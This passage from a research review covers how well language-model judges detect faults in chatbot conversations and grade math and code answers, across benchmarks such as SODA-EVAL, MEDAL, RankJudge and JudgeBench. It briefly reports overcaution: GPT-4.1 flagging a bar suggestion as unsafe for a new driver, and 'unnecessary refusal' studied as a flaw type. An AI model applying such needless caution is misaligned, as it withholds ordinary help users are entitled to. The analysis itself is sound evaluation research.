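| The reply alone | Uninterpretable; antisocial | Fluency (typos and grammar); non-textual (narration); antisocial |
| The reply and the turn before it | Ignores the user; irrelevant; lacks empathy | Engagement (lacks an expected behavior or emotion) |
| An earlier statement | Contradicts itself; contradicts the user; redundant | Coherence (contradicts or ignores earlier information); repetition; gender pronoun |
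| Knowledge from outside the conversation | Contradicts common knowledge; gets a fact wrong | Common sense |
| The whole conversation | None | Assumption |

The sorting of errors is approximate. A reply can lack empathy because of something the user said ten turns earlier, and a contradiction can occur within a single reply.

Before having GPT-4 label SODA, Mendonça and colleagues analyzed 100 of its dialogues by hand. They compared the results with those for ABC-Eval's chatbots, which date from before 2022. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a reply can have more than one fault.

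| Fault | ABC-Eval chatbots | SODA (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 71% |
| Relevance | 48% | 0% |
| Common sense | 28% | 12% |
| Coherence | 15% | 14% |
| Repetition | 7% | 8% |
| Fluency | 1% | 0% |
| Other, such as empathy | 13% | 6% |

Relevance errors had nearly disappeared, while contradictions were about as common as before. Half of the contradictions were with the speaker's own earlier statements and half with the other speaker's.

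The comparison exaggerates how much chatbots had improved. The 48% for relevance includes ABC-Eval's label for a change of topic, which isn't necessarily a fault, and the 28% for common sense includes factual errors. The conversations also differed, since the SODA dialogues had no real user for GPT-3.5 to misunderstand. Still, SODA had hardly any faults left that a judge could spot immediately. GPT-4's labels for the full *SODA-EVAL* set were similar. GPT-4 found no fault in about 75% of the replies, and the most common problem was coherence, at 6.9%.

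### Early tests with ChatGPT and GPT-4

Finch and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, could detect nine ABC-Eval behaviors, eight of them faults and the ninth an empathetic reply. Two people labeled each of the 1,634 replies in the test set, which came from 108 conversations. ChatGPT had to explain its reasoning and then answer yes or no about one behavior in one reply. When the researchers gave it a whole conversation to label, it often skipped replies.

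They also tested older classifiers, each trained to detect a specific kind of behavior. Such classifiers existed for only six of the nine behaviors, with none for contradicting common knowledge, contradicting the user or being redundant. ChatGPT often did better than the classifiers, but the researchers considered neither close enough to human performance to be satisfactory.

Some of ChatGPT's errors may have come from the instructions. The guidelines written for human annotators worked badly as a prompt, so the researchers had to revise them. Adding the annotators' examples made ChatGPT's answers worse. A judge can therefore miss a fault because it misapplies the definition, even if it could follow the reasoning.

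The 2024 study with the home-country example tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 SODA dialogues. Three experts found no fluency errors but judged 12 of the dialogues incoherent. GPT-4 flagged six dialogues as incoherent and was right about two, for a recall of 17% and a precision of 33%. GPT-3.5 flagged only one and was right. Its verdicts correlated more strongly with the experts' (0.27 against 0.17), although it found half as many of the incoherent dialogues.

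GPT-4's ratings correlated more strongly with the experts' on common sense (0.34 to 0.43, depending on which of three prompts it received) than on coherence (0.17 to 0.25). Mendonça and colleagues suggest that a judge can usually recognize an illogical action directly but must go back through the conversation to find a contradiction. That is plausible, but 12 incoherent dialogues are too few to settle it. The prompt also made a large difference, with GPT-3.5's correlation for common sense ranging from 0.04 to 0.34 across the same three prompts. The prompt with which GPT-4 found two of the 12 incoherent dialogues asked for four numbers and no explanation, so GPT-4 couldn't write out a comparison before answering.

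### Newer judges in six languages

In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) repeated this kind of test with 12 newer judges, half of them reasoning models. They used 600 dialogues, 100 each in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. Language models played the users, and eight chatbots with downloadable weights answered them. Human annotators trained in linguistics marked each dialogue for eight kinds of fault and gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. Each language had two annotators, except German and Spanish, which had one. The judges received the same guidelines as the annotators. The researchers left out dialogues in which a chatbot slipped into another language, because simple rules can catch that. They relied on GPT-4.1's labels to find enough faulty dialogues, which may have favored faults that GPT-4.1 can detect.

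Each judge received two F1 scores for each kind of fault, one for finding faulty dialogues and one for recognizing sound ones. All the judges were about as good as people at recognizing sound dialogues, but most were much worse at finding faults. The best judges came close to human performance on factual errors, uninterpretable text and repetition, but their F1 scores were below 0.4 for missing empathy and failures of common sense. In statistical tests, both sets of human annotations outperformed the best judge on every kind of fault except uninterpretable text.

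The good results on dialogues without a given fault mean little, because most dialogues don't have that fault. In the four languages with two annotators, the published agreement figures imply that each annotator found a failure of common sense in an average of 20 of 400 dialogues. A judge that never flagged this failure would have an F1 of 0.97 for recognizing the dialogues without it.

The reasoning models found more of the faults, and their advantage was largest for empathy and common sense. It came mainly from higher recall. OpenAI's models were an exception, since those without reasoning generally did as well as those with it. The correlations between the judges' overall scores and people's are less consistent:

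| Judges compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct and Thinking | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5, reasoning off and on | 0.46 | 0.45 |

In most of these pairs, the models also differ in training or generation, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. GPT-5 is the cleanest comparison, because the researchers ran it with its reasoning setting at "none" and at "medium". Reasoning made almost no difference to its overall scores.

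### One flaw in one turn

Tang and colleagues planted the flaws themselves, so they did not need human labels. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations, with both conversations in a pair about the same computer science paper, biomedical text or company annual report. One conversation had a single flaw in one chatbot turn, and the other had none. GPT-5.5 then checked that the flaw appeared in the intended turn and nowhere else, and that the document supported everything else the chatbot said. Of 1,200 pairs, 652 remained after these checks and further filtering.

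The 21 judges had to name the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw, and they got credit only if all three answers were right. An ordinary pairwise comparison would have given credit to a judge that chose the better conversation but got the turn or the type of flaw wrong.

The researchers put judges and pairs on a common scale, similar to chess ratings. If a judge has rating S and a pair has difficulty D, the estimated chance that the judge gets full credit is

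P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − S)/400))

The judges' ratings ranged from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1,959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 came second, but fell to seventh in a smaller test with conversations written by Claude Opus 4.7. The difficulty of the pairs depended strongly on the type of flaw:

| Flaw | What the chatbot does | Median difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Missed clarification | Answers an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant | 1,525 |
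| Disorganized answer | Buries the key point among other correct details | 1,475 |
| Evasion | Looks thorough but avoids the central point | In between |
| Self-contradiction | Conflicts with something it said earlier | In between |
| Forgotten instruction | Violates a request from early in the conversation | In between |
| Fabricated answer | Invents an answer that isn't in the document | 849 |
| Unnecessary refusal | Claims the document has no answer when it does | 849 |

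For a typical missed clarification, the formula gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a 92% chance of full credit. The chance is 48% for Claude Opus 4.7, which is in the middle of the ranking, and 2% for gpt-oss-120b, which is second from last. For a typical fabricated answer, the chance is over 99% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 53% for gpt-oss-120b.

The two hardest types of error to detect, disorganized answers and missed clarifications, don't obviously require the most searching through the conversation. A judge can recognize a disorganized answer from the question and the answer. In one pair of responses, both chatbots make the same three corrections to a user's account of a paper, but one begins with the most important correction and the other with a minor technical setting. To detect a missed clarification, the judge has to decide whether the user's question was ambiguous, and the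 preceding turns are often enough to tell. Contradictions and forgotten instructions, which require the judge to look back, are of medium difficulty.

Missed clarifications may be hard to detect partly because people disagree about them. The researchers checked a random sample of 120 pairs from a set of 703 and found 17 with doubtful labels, 11 of which were missed clarifications. The sample should contain about 23 missed clarifications, so nearly half of them were doubtful. The result for disorganized answers is also uncertain, since the final set has only 30 such pairs. GPT-5.5 had trouble writing answers that were disorganized enough to count as flawed but had no other fault.

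Weaker judges tended to overuse the evasion label, despite an instruction in the prompt not to default to a familiar category. Evasions made up about 17% of the flaws but roughly 58% of the most biased judge's answers. The weakest judges almost never named missed clarifications or unnecessary refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro named each type of flaw about as often as it occurred.

Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that the types don't overlap and that weaker judges default to the evasion label because they reason poorly. But the definitions may have contributed, because they describe both evasive replies and unnecessary refusals as hedging. Even the four best judges mistook some disorganized answers and missed clarifications for evasion. The weaker judges were also worse at locating the flaw, so mislabeling only partly explains their low ratings. When the researchers ignored the type and gave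 credit for identifying the right conversation and turn, the gaps between judges narrowed but their order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.97).

The length of a judge's reasoning did not reliably predict its rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 1,700 tokens (words or parts of words) per pair, while several judges in the middle of the ranking wrote between 7,000 and 10,000. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote about 550 and did worse than the older Opus 4.6. The researchers attribute this to a change that lets Opus 4.7 decide how much to think, and believe it often stops too early. They tried four other prompts, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that required Opus 4.7 to compare possible flaw types, but it did not match Opus 4.6 with any of them.

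### Is reasoning what makes these errors hard?

Mendonça and colleagues argue in *SODA-EVAL* that small judges do poorly because most faults in modern chatbots' replies take some reasoning to identify. The examples above and the higher recall of most reasoning models in *MEDAL* make this plausible. But none of these studies measures how many steps of reasoning a fault requires, so none shows that faults become harder to find as the number of steps grows.

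Small judges can miss faults that take little reasoning to detect. Those in *SODA-EVAL* often missed engagement faults, as well as contradictions and failures of common sense, yet most of the engagement faults were unhelpful or vague replies such as "ok" or "sure". A judge can easily recognize that a reply is short and vague, but it must also decide whether that is bad enough to count as a fault, and people could reasonably disagree with GPT-4 about this.

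Disagreement between people also limits how well a judge can score. The agreement figures in *MEDAL* are enough to calculate how well the two annotators would do if each were graded against the other. The table covers the 400 dialogues in the four languages with two annotators.

| Fault | Average number flagged per annotator | Flagged by both | F1 between annotators | Best judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
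| Factual error | 57.5 | 48 | 0.83 | Close to people |
| Incoherence | 100.5 | 60 | 0.60 | Below people |
| Lack of common sense | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | Below 0.4 |
| Lack of empathy | 28 | 14 | 0.50 | Below 0.4 |
| Repetition | 62 | 28 | 0.45 | Close to people |

On missing empathy, a second human annotator would have scored only 0.50, so much of the gap between a score below 0.4 and a perfect score of 1 comes from disagreement between people. The same is true of common sense, where the second annotator would have scored 0.55.

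Disagreement between annotators doesn't fully explain why the judges did worse on some faults. The annotators agreed least about repetition, yet the best judges did nearly as well as people on it. The judges fell further short of the human level on empathy and common sense. Something else must have made those faults harder for them, and failing to make the necessary inferences is a reasonable candidate. But the numbers are small, and both annotators saw a failure of common sense in only 11 dialogues. The judges' scores also include German and Spanish, which the annotators' scores do not. The judges are models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

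Several steps of inference can also lead a judge to a verdict that most people wouldn't share. In one of the Chinese dialogues, a user who has just got her driver's license wants to go out for a cocktail, and the chatbot recommends a bar. GPT-4.1 flagged this as unsafe and lacking in common sense, because encouraging a new driver to drink could condone drunk driving. But the user may not intend to drive to the bar. More reasoning wouldn't necessarily correct such a verdict, because the judge may be applying a stricter standard of caution than the user would.

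Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

- Researchers could write versions of the same contradiction that require one, two or three inferences, and keep only those that a large group of people all recognize as contradictions. If judges miss more of them as the number of inferences grows, reasoning is part of the difficulty.
- They could give the judge the missing step, for example by adding to the prompt that hair takes months to grow back. A judge that then flags the stylist's reply had failed to make the inference. A judge that still accepts the reply probably has a different standard.
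- They could have many people label each reply. If judges mostly miss faults on which people are split, disagreement is the likelier cause. If they also miss faults that everyone recognizes, it isn't.
- They could run the same model with reasoning on and off, as in the GPT-5 comparison, but only on faults that everyone recognizes.

All of these depend on the judge comparing the reply with the rest of the conversation, but it may be able to find the fault without doing so. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found this problem in tests where a judge has to locate the faulty step in the log of an AI agent's work. One test used 311 logs with planted faults. A simple classifier that looked at the words of each step separately found the faulty step every time. It couldn't compare steps, so the planted faults must have differed in wording from the other steps. GPT-4.1, which saw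 the whole log, found 59% of the faulty steps.

The same check would work for chatbots. Researchers could show a judge the reply without the earlier turns. If the judge still flags a contradiction with one of those turns, it must be relying on some other clue. Such clues are a risk in *RankJudge*, which had a language model write the flaws. It told the model to keep the flawed turn similar to the others in tone and length and to avoid phrases that would give the flaw away, but it didn't test whether judges could find the flaws without the earlier turns.

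Errors that a model makes on its own may contain fewer clues of this kind. In another set of agent logs, Xu and Gao compared planted errors with natural ones. A classifier that saw only the words of the current turn located 66% of the planted errors but 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, which could read all the turns up to that point, located 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones.

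## When the judge must work out the right answer

People can reasonably disagree about whether a reply lacks empathy, but problems in mathematics, code and logic have answers that don't depend on taste, as do many questions that call for specialist knowledge. A wrong reply to such a problem can still be fluent, polite and consistent with the rest of the conversation. To find the fault, a judge has to know the right answer, work it out, or find a mistake in the reply's steps.

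### Solving and checking

A judge can solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the reply's, or it can check the reply's steps. Checking is easier than solving when the answer is quick to test. If a chatbot claims that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, one multiplication confirms it, although finding those factors takes a search. If it claims that 8,053 is prime, the judge has to rule out every possible factor, which is as much work as the original problem.

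When a reply includes its steps, a judge can show that the working is faulty by finding one invalid step, but it has to check every step before accepting the working. Code is harder to check than it looks because a program can handle ordinary inputs and fail on a rare one, and a judge that can't run the program has to identify that input.

Solving the problem and comparing answers works badly when the judge makes the same mistakes as the chatbot. Suppose a judge solves a share s of the problems and prefers whichever of two replies matches its own answer. When its answer is wrong, it matches the wrong reply with probability m and otherwise matches neither, so the judge guesses. Then

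accuracy = s + (1 − s)(1 − m) / 2

A judge that solves 60% of the problems gets 80% of the verdicts right if its wrong answers never match the wrong reply, but only 60% if they always do.

A judge can also copy a mistake from the reply it is evaluating. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on math answers, it failed in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the failures to 6, though it still often repeated an error from the replies. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate prompt, without seeing the replies, and then received its own solution as a reference.

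### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

The researchers behind *JudgeBench*, released in October 2024, built its 350 pairs of one correct and one wrong reply in five steps:

1. They collected hard questions with known answers, including college-level exam questions in 14 subjects, logic puzzles, competition math and programming contest problems.
2. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times.
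3. They graded the answers automatically and had GPT-4o-mini grade them as well. They dropped any answer on which the two grades differed, usually because of its formatting.
4. They discarded every question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong.
5. They paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each remaining question.

GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to 347 of the 1,400 exam questions, and the researchers kept 11 pairs per subject. The final set has 154 pairs on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on coding.

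The method assumes that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Having the same model write both replies also removes some clues that a judge could otherwise use. The replies have the same style, and correct ones average 562 tokens, compared with 561 for incorrect ones.

However, the pairs may be unusually hard for the model that wrote them. To test this, the researchers built another 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude scored 64% on GPT-4o's pairs but only 45% on its own. GPT-4o scored 57% on its own pairs and 54% on Claude's, so Claude's pairs also seem to be harder in general.

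### Why a score of 50% can mean different things

Each judge compares every pair of replies twice, with their order swapped the second time. It gets credit if it picks the correct reply both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. It gets no credit if it picks the correct reply once and the wrong one the other time, or if it declares two ties.

A judge that flips a coin for each verdict has a ½ × ½ = 25% chance of being right both times. A judge that picks one reply at random and keeps that choice when the order is swapped scores 50%. A judge that always picks the reply shown first scores 0%.

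GPT-4o scored 51% with a prompt that asked only for a verdict, and 57% with a prompt that told it to write its own answer first. The researchers describe the 51% as no better than random guessing, but that is true only if each guess stays the same when the two responses are swapped. They also call most of the fine-tuned judges well below the random baseline. One of these, JudgeLM-7B, scored 25%, about the same as independent coin flips would, and gave inconsistent verdicts on 60% of the pairs.

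The effect of the rule is easiest to see with a fine-tuned judge from Skywork that never declared a tie. It was right in both orders on 53% of the pairs, changed its choice on 19%, and was wrong in both orders on the remaining 28%. Whenever a judge changes its choice, it is right in exactly one of the two orders. If a is its average accuracy over the two orders and f is the share of pairs on which it changes its choice, then

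score under the two-order rule = a − f/2

The Skywork judge therefore has an average accuracy of about 63%, ten points above its official score.

### Scores in 2024 and 2026

In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues used the same pairs but counted only one verdict for each. GPT-4o got 67% right, compared with 57% in the original study. It was an old model by then, so the increase probably comes mostly from the more lenient scoring, though the prompts also differed.

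They also measured how often most of the judges changed their verdicts after a swap, which lets us estimate scores under the original rule. The last column below uses the formula above and ignores ties.

| Judge | Correct, one verdict per pair | Kappa | Verdict changes after a swap | Estimated score under the two-order rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.841 | 2.0% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 2.2% | 94% |
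| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 10.5% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 0.325 | 38.0% | 49% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | 0.289 | 36.7% | 46% |

The estimate for GPT-4o-mini is close to the 50% it scored in 2024, so the conversion seems reasonable. The best judges have improved under either rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge without built-in reasoning in the original study, at 64%, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, reached only 81% at its highest setting. But Qwen 3 8B would still score below 50%.

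Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa, but Gemini 3.1 Pro judged about three more pairs correctly, so the results don't show which is better. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning for Claude and Qwen and limited Gemini's to 128 tokens, but the judges could still write some reasoning in their visible answers.

Later models have not clearly improved on these scores. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6, both with reasoning, and cites a result of 93.1% for GPT-6. Subramanian's own figures use a third scoring rule, which averages the judge's probabilities over both orders before choosing a winner. Under this rule, a judge that picks different winners in the two orders can still get credit if it is more confident in the order where it is right.

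The strongest judges now score so close to the maximum on JudgeBench that it can no longer separate them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already found in *CodeJudgeBench* that Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on JudgeBench's coding pairs. They built harder pairs from the mistakes of newer models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82% on those.

### Can a judge grade what it can't solve?

JudgeBench also had four models answer the questions directly. For three of them, the table compares the share of questions each solved with the share of pairs each judged correctly.

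| Model | Math: solved | Math: judged | Coding: solved | Coding: judged | All: solved | All: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% | 55% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% | 65% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% | 40% | 47% |

Judging was easier than solving in math but harder in coding. The fourth model, Llama 3.1 405B, showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that logical errors in math are easier to spot than errors in code. A model that writes a program can also choose a method it can handle, while a judge has to follow someone else's.

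The overall scores for solving and judging are close, which the researchers take as evidence that the two abilities are correlated. But the two tasks aren't directly comparable. Judging is easier because it only requires choosing between two replies, although the need to choose consistently adds some difficulty. The researchers also prompted each judge to write its own answer before comparing the replies, so the judging score partly measures solving.

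Jiang and colleagues provide another comparison, with 5,352 pairs across three kinds of coding task. The judge chooses between two programs, two repairs of a broken program (with the error message shown), or two test cases, each with an input and the expected output. A test case has no working to check, so the judge has to calculate the output from the problem statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 85% of the repair pairs, 82% of the program pairs and 79% of the test-case pairs. Most of the other judges were also least accurate on test cases.

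Their study also found that when judges scored the two programs in a pair separately, from 1 to 5, they gave both the same score about half the time, although only one program worked.

### What a reference answer adds

A judge that is given the right answer doesn't need to work it out. Subramanian tested this with 14 decision models, which choose among fixed options and give a probability for each, without writing any text. Without a reference answer, their accuracy in choosing between two JudgeBench replies ranged from 67% to 85%. GPT-5.6, with reasoning, then wrote a short reference answer to each question, and the decision models only had to check whether a reply's final answer agreed with it. Their accuracy rose to between 82% and 93%, and 11 of the 14 did about as well as GPT-5.6 did when it judged the pairs itself with reasoning.

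Decision models can't write out a solution, so this is strong evidence that they mainly lacked the right answer rather than the ability to compare answers. Kev-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model and the weakest of the 14, improved from 67% to 88%.

References save the most money when a chatbot has written many replies to the same question. Choosing the best of 16 replies cost about half a cent with one reference from GPT-5.6 and 16 calls to a decision model called Jev. Having GPT-5.6 judge all the replies with reasoning cost about 8 cents and was no more accurate. For a single pair, the reference accounts for most of the cost, so the saving is much smaller. Kev-4B with references cost $4.47 per 1,000 JudgeBench verdicts, compared with $6.76 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

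The reference can come from a person instead of a model. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on chatbot replies that people had labeled as correct or incorrect, including replies to finance questions. Judges agreed less with those labels on questions they couldn't answer themselves. With human-written references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the labels more than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written references.

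If a reference is wrong, a judge that follows it will reject correct replies and accept wrong ones that make the same mistake. The earlier formula applies here too, with s as the share of references that are right. Wrong references may be why none of Subramanian's decision models did much better than GPT-5.6, which wrote the references. His prompt described each reference as a "trusted solution", which gave the decision models no reason to question it. A wrong reference also affects the grading of every reply to the same question, so grading more replies to that question doesn't average out the error.

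Even a correct reference can hurt when a question has many good answers. In RewardBench 2, a judge picks the best of four replies. On prompts with precise instructions, Kev-4B picked correctly 28% of the time with a reference, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 50% of the time when it instead checked each reply against a list of yes-or-no criteria. The reference answered the question but didn't show whether a reply had followed the instructions. References also helped Kev-4B less with code than with other JudgeBench questions, probably because a short answer can't show whether a long program works.

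### What reasoning before the verdict adds

Jiang and colleagues found that reasoning models were much better judges of code than models without built-in reasoning. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, averaged 66%, while a 70-billion-parameter judge that Meta had trained specifically for grading averaged 56%. But Qwen3-8B is newer, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference, as in most of the *MEDAL* comparisons.

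JudgeBench tested o3-mini at three reasoning settings. The model scored 71% at low, 77% at medium and 81% at high. Between low and high, scores rose most in logic puzzles (69% to 90%) and coding (83% to 100%), and only about four or five points in math and knowledge.

Subramanian compared two models with and without reasoning. Without it, they could write only a verdict and a probability.

| Task | GPT-5.6, no reasoning | GPT-5.6, reasoning | Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning |
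|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench: pick the correct reply | 84% | 93% | 66% | 84% |
| LLMBar: pick the reply that follows instructions | 88% | 90% | 67% | 85% |
| RewardBench 2: pick the best of four | 83% | 88% | 72% | 85% |
| PPE: find a correct reply among 16 | 74% | 91% | Not tested | Not tested |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.6 most where a reply is simply right or wrong, and very little in judging whether replies followed instructions. It helped the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B a great deal on all three tasks, and with reasoning that model matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning on JudgeBench. But Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, and on many items it reached its limit of 4,000 tokens and had to give a verdict before it had finished reasoning.

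Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, switched reasoning on and off in three small Qwen3 models on JudgeBench and two other benchmarks. Reasoning improved judging most, relative to the extra tokens used, on math and coding questions. It helped little on knowledge and safety questions, and some results got worse. They found that reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something and made little difference when the better reply was obvious. In some failures, reasoning led the judge to consider irrelevant points.

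*SLMJury* (2026) found almost the opposite for math, where 8 of 13 small judges did better with a quick verdict than with extended reasoning. On general tasks, 8 of 13 did better with reasoning. The paper suggests that extra reasoning adds little when a judge can check a number or a symbol. The difficulty of the problems may also explain the conflict, since *SLMJury* includes GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, whereas JudgeBench keeps only questions that GPT-4o sometimes gets wrong. *SLMJury*'s result is also weak evidence about small judges in general, because 13 coin flips would give at least 8 heads 29% of the time.

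Reasoning helps judges with some specialist questions more than others. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark in Chinese, found that reasoning usually improved verdicts on legal replies, and that no language was consistently better to reason in. Legal questions often require a judge to apply a rule to a case, which takes more steps than recalling a fact. On questions of factual recall, Zhang and colleagues found that verdicts with and without reasoning usually agreed. Thinking for longer may not help a judge that doesn't know the relevant fact.

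Developers can get written reasoning without a reasoning model by splitting the work into several prompts. In *Verdict*, Kalra and Tang (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against each reply in a pair, then judge the pair from those arguments. GPT-4o scored 64% on JudgeBench this way, up from 57% with the prompt that told it to write its own answer first. The method takes five model calls per verdict instead of one. The weaker reasoning models of the time, such as o1-mini at 66%, did slightly better. Kalra and Tang work for Haize Labs, which developed the software they tested.

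Because reasoning is expensive and doesn't always help, Zhang and colleagues trained a program to decide when to use it. For each pair z, the program chooses a mode a, with or without reasoning. It aims to

maximize E[r(z, a)] subject to E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

where r is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, c is the cost in tokens, and C is the average budget per verdict. The pairs that a judge meets in use may differ from those in training, so the researchers optimize for the worst case among mixes of pairs that are close to the training data.

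Subramanian tried a simpler approach, in which a decision model judges every pair and sends its low-confidence cases to Claude Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, one such combination matched Opus's accuracy of 91.7% while sending it only 17% of the pairs, at about a fifth of the cost. On JudgeBench, the same decision model sent 41% of the pairs to Opus, and accuracy was still about three points lower than with Opus alone.

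## How closely smaller models match a strong judge

Sending only the difficult cases to a strong model saves money, but a small judge that could work alone would save more. It could also run on the developer's own computer, which keeps users' conversations private, and an outside company's model updates wouldn't change its verdicts. In 2024, *SODA-EVAL* tested how well small models could judge ordinary conversation, and the results were discouraging. Later small judges have done much better, but mostly on easier tasks.

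### Small models and GPT-4's scores

GPT-4 graded 122,648 replies in 10,000 dialogues for *SODA-EVAL*. Mendonça and colleagues held out 12,237 of the replies as a test set and had six smaller, open-weight models score each one from 1 to 5. They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is closely related to the model that wrote the dialogues. Each prompt contained zero to five graded examples, and the researchers published only each model's best result. They then fine-tuned the six smaller models on GPT-4's judgments and tested them again. The table gives Spearman correlations with GPT-4's scores.

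| Model | Parameters | Prompt only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl | 3 billion | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 1.8 billion | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 4 billion | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not public | 0.30 | Not tested |

With a prompt alone, no model scored above about 0.30. UniEval, a 2022 evaluator that predates this generation of chat models, scored 0.13, higher than three of the models in the table. For comparison, GPT-4's own scores correlated at 0.73 with the average human rating on a sample of 100 replies.

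Model size explains only some of the differences. The larger Qwen models did better than the smaller ones, but Flan-T5-xl, Qwen1.5-4B and Phi-3-mini are of similar size and had correlations of 0.09, 0.23 and 0.30. Phi-3-mini also matched Llama-3-8B, which is twice as large. Mendonça and colleagues think Phi-3-mini probably did well because it learned to follow instructions from better data. With more than 12,000 replies, the random error in each correlation is only about 0.01, so the three models at 0.30 are tied, but most of the other differences are not due to chance.

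The test set lowers these figures somewhat because GPT-4 gave 81% of the replies a 5, leaving little variation for a judge to match. Under the earlier formula for random errors, a judge whose scores are typically off by one point would have a correlation of about 0.70 on such a set, compared with 0.82 on evenly spread scores. That difference is too small to explain a correlation of 0.30.

### What the small judges missed

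Mendonça and colleagues also checked the comments that came with the scores, because a score alone doesn't show whether the judge noticed the fault. They used a sample of 200 replies for which people had already reviewed GPT-4's verdicts. A comment counted as valid if it read fluently and named all the faults in the reply. The table shows the share of faulty replies with a valid comment, first for all faults and then excluding engagement faults, such as vagueness.

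| Judge | All faults | Without engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 27% | 62% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 28% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36% | 68% |
| Phi-3-mini, fine-tuned | 49% | 77% |
| Qwen1.5-4B, fine-tuned | 41% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 40% | 69% |

The models rarely reported faults in replies that had none. About 30% of the sample had no faults, and the published totals imply that Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B commented correctly on nearly all of those replies. When the models did report a fault, they were usually right, and they found most of the language errors and stray narration. But they missed many contradictions, failures of common sense and engagement faults. Their precision was therefore high and their recall low, although the paper gives no figures for either.

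Low recall alone can produce a weak correlation. Suppose a share p of the replies deserve a 2 and the rest a 5. A judge finds a share R of the faulty ones, gives those a 2, and gives everything else a 5. Then

r = √(R(1 − p) / (1 − pR))

If a fifth of the replies are faulty and the judge flags 15% of those and no others, it agrees with the reference on 83% of all replies, but the correlation is only 0.35. If it flags half of the faulty replies and no others, the correlation rises to 0.67.

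The figures that exclude engagement probably overstate the judges' performance. Excluding engagement raised each untuned model's share of valid comments on the whole sample by 24 percentage points, and GPT-4 had reported an engagement fault in 23.5% of the sample. The untuned models therefore seem to have missed nearly all the engagement faults, and replies with no other fault seem to have counted as successes once engagement was excluded. If so, Phi-3-mini found at most half of the remaining faults before fine-tuning, rather than 62%, and about two-thirds afterward.

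Mendonça and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo recognized more engagement faults because OpenAI probably trained it on data similar to GPT-4's. But GPT-3.5 Turbo keeps more than half of its lead over the other untuned models when engagement is left out, so judging engagement as GPT-4 does can't be the main reason for that lead.

### What examples in the prompt can teach

*SODA-EVAL* doesn't show whether graded examples helped, because it doesn't report separate zero-shot and few-shot results. Examples could plausibly help by showing a judge the output format, which small models don't always follow from instructions alone. Flan-T5-xl, for instance, never produced a usable explanation.

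Examples also show how severe the scale is. GPT-4 gave a 2 to the stylist who thought a short haircut could easily become a longer one. It gave a 3 to a girl who accuses another child of taking things without asking, although he has just asked her for the baseball. Nothing in the small models' prompt indicates that one slip of logic lowers the score by three points and one misremembered request lowers it by two.

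A judge given examples still has to find the fault in each new conversation. An example about haircuts doesn't tell it which fact would spoil a surprise party or which earlier remark a new reply contradicts. A few examples also can't cover every kind of fault. In *SODA-EVAL*, the first examples came from GPT-4's prompt, which had one sound reply and one faulty reply, and the rest came from the training set. If the researchers drew those at random, a prompt with five examples had about an even chance of containing only one reply that scored below 5, which could make the judge lenient.

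Correlation could also understate the benefit, since it doesn't change when a judge learns to score every response one point lower.

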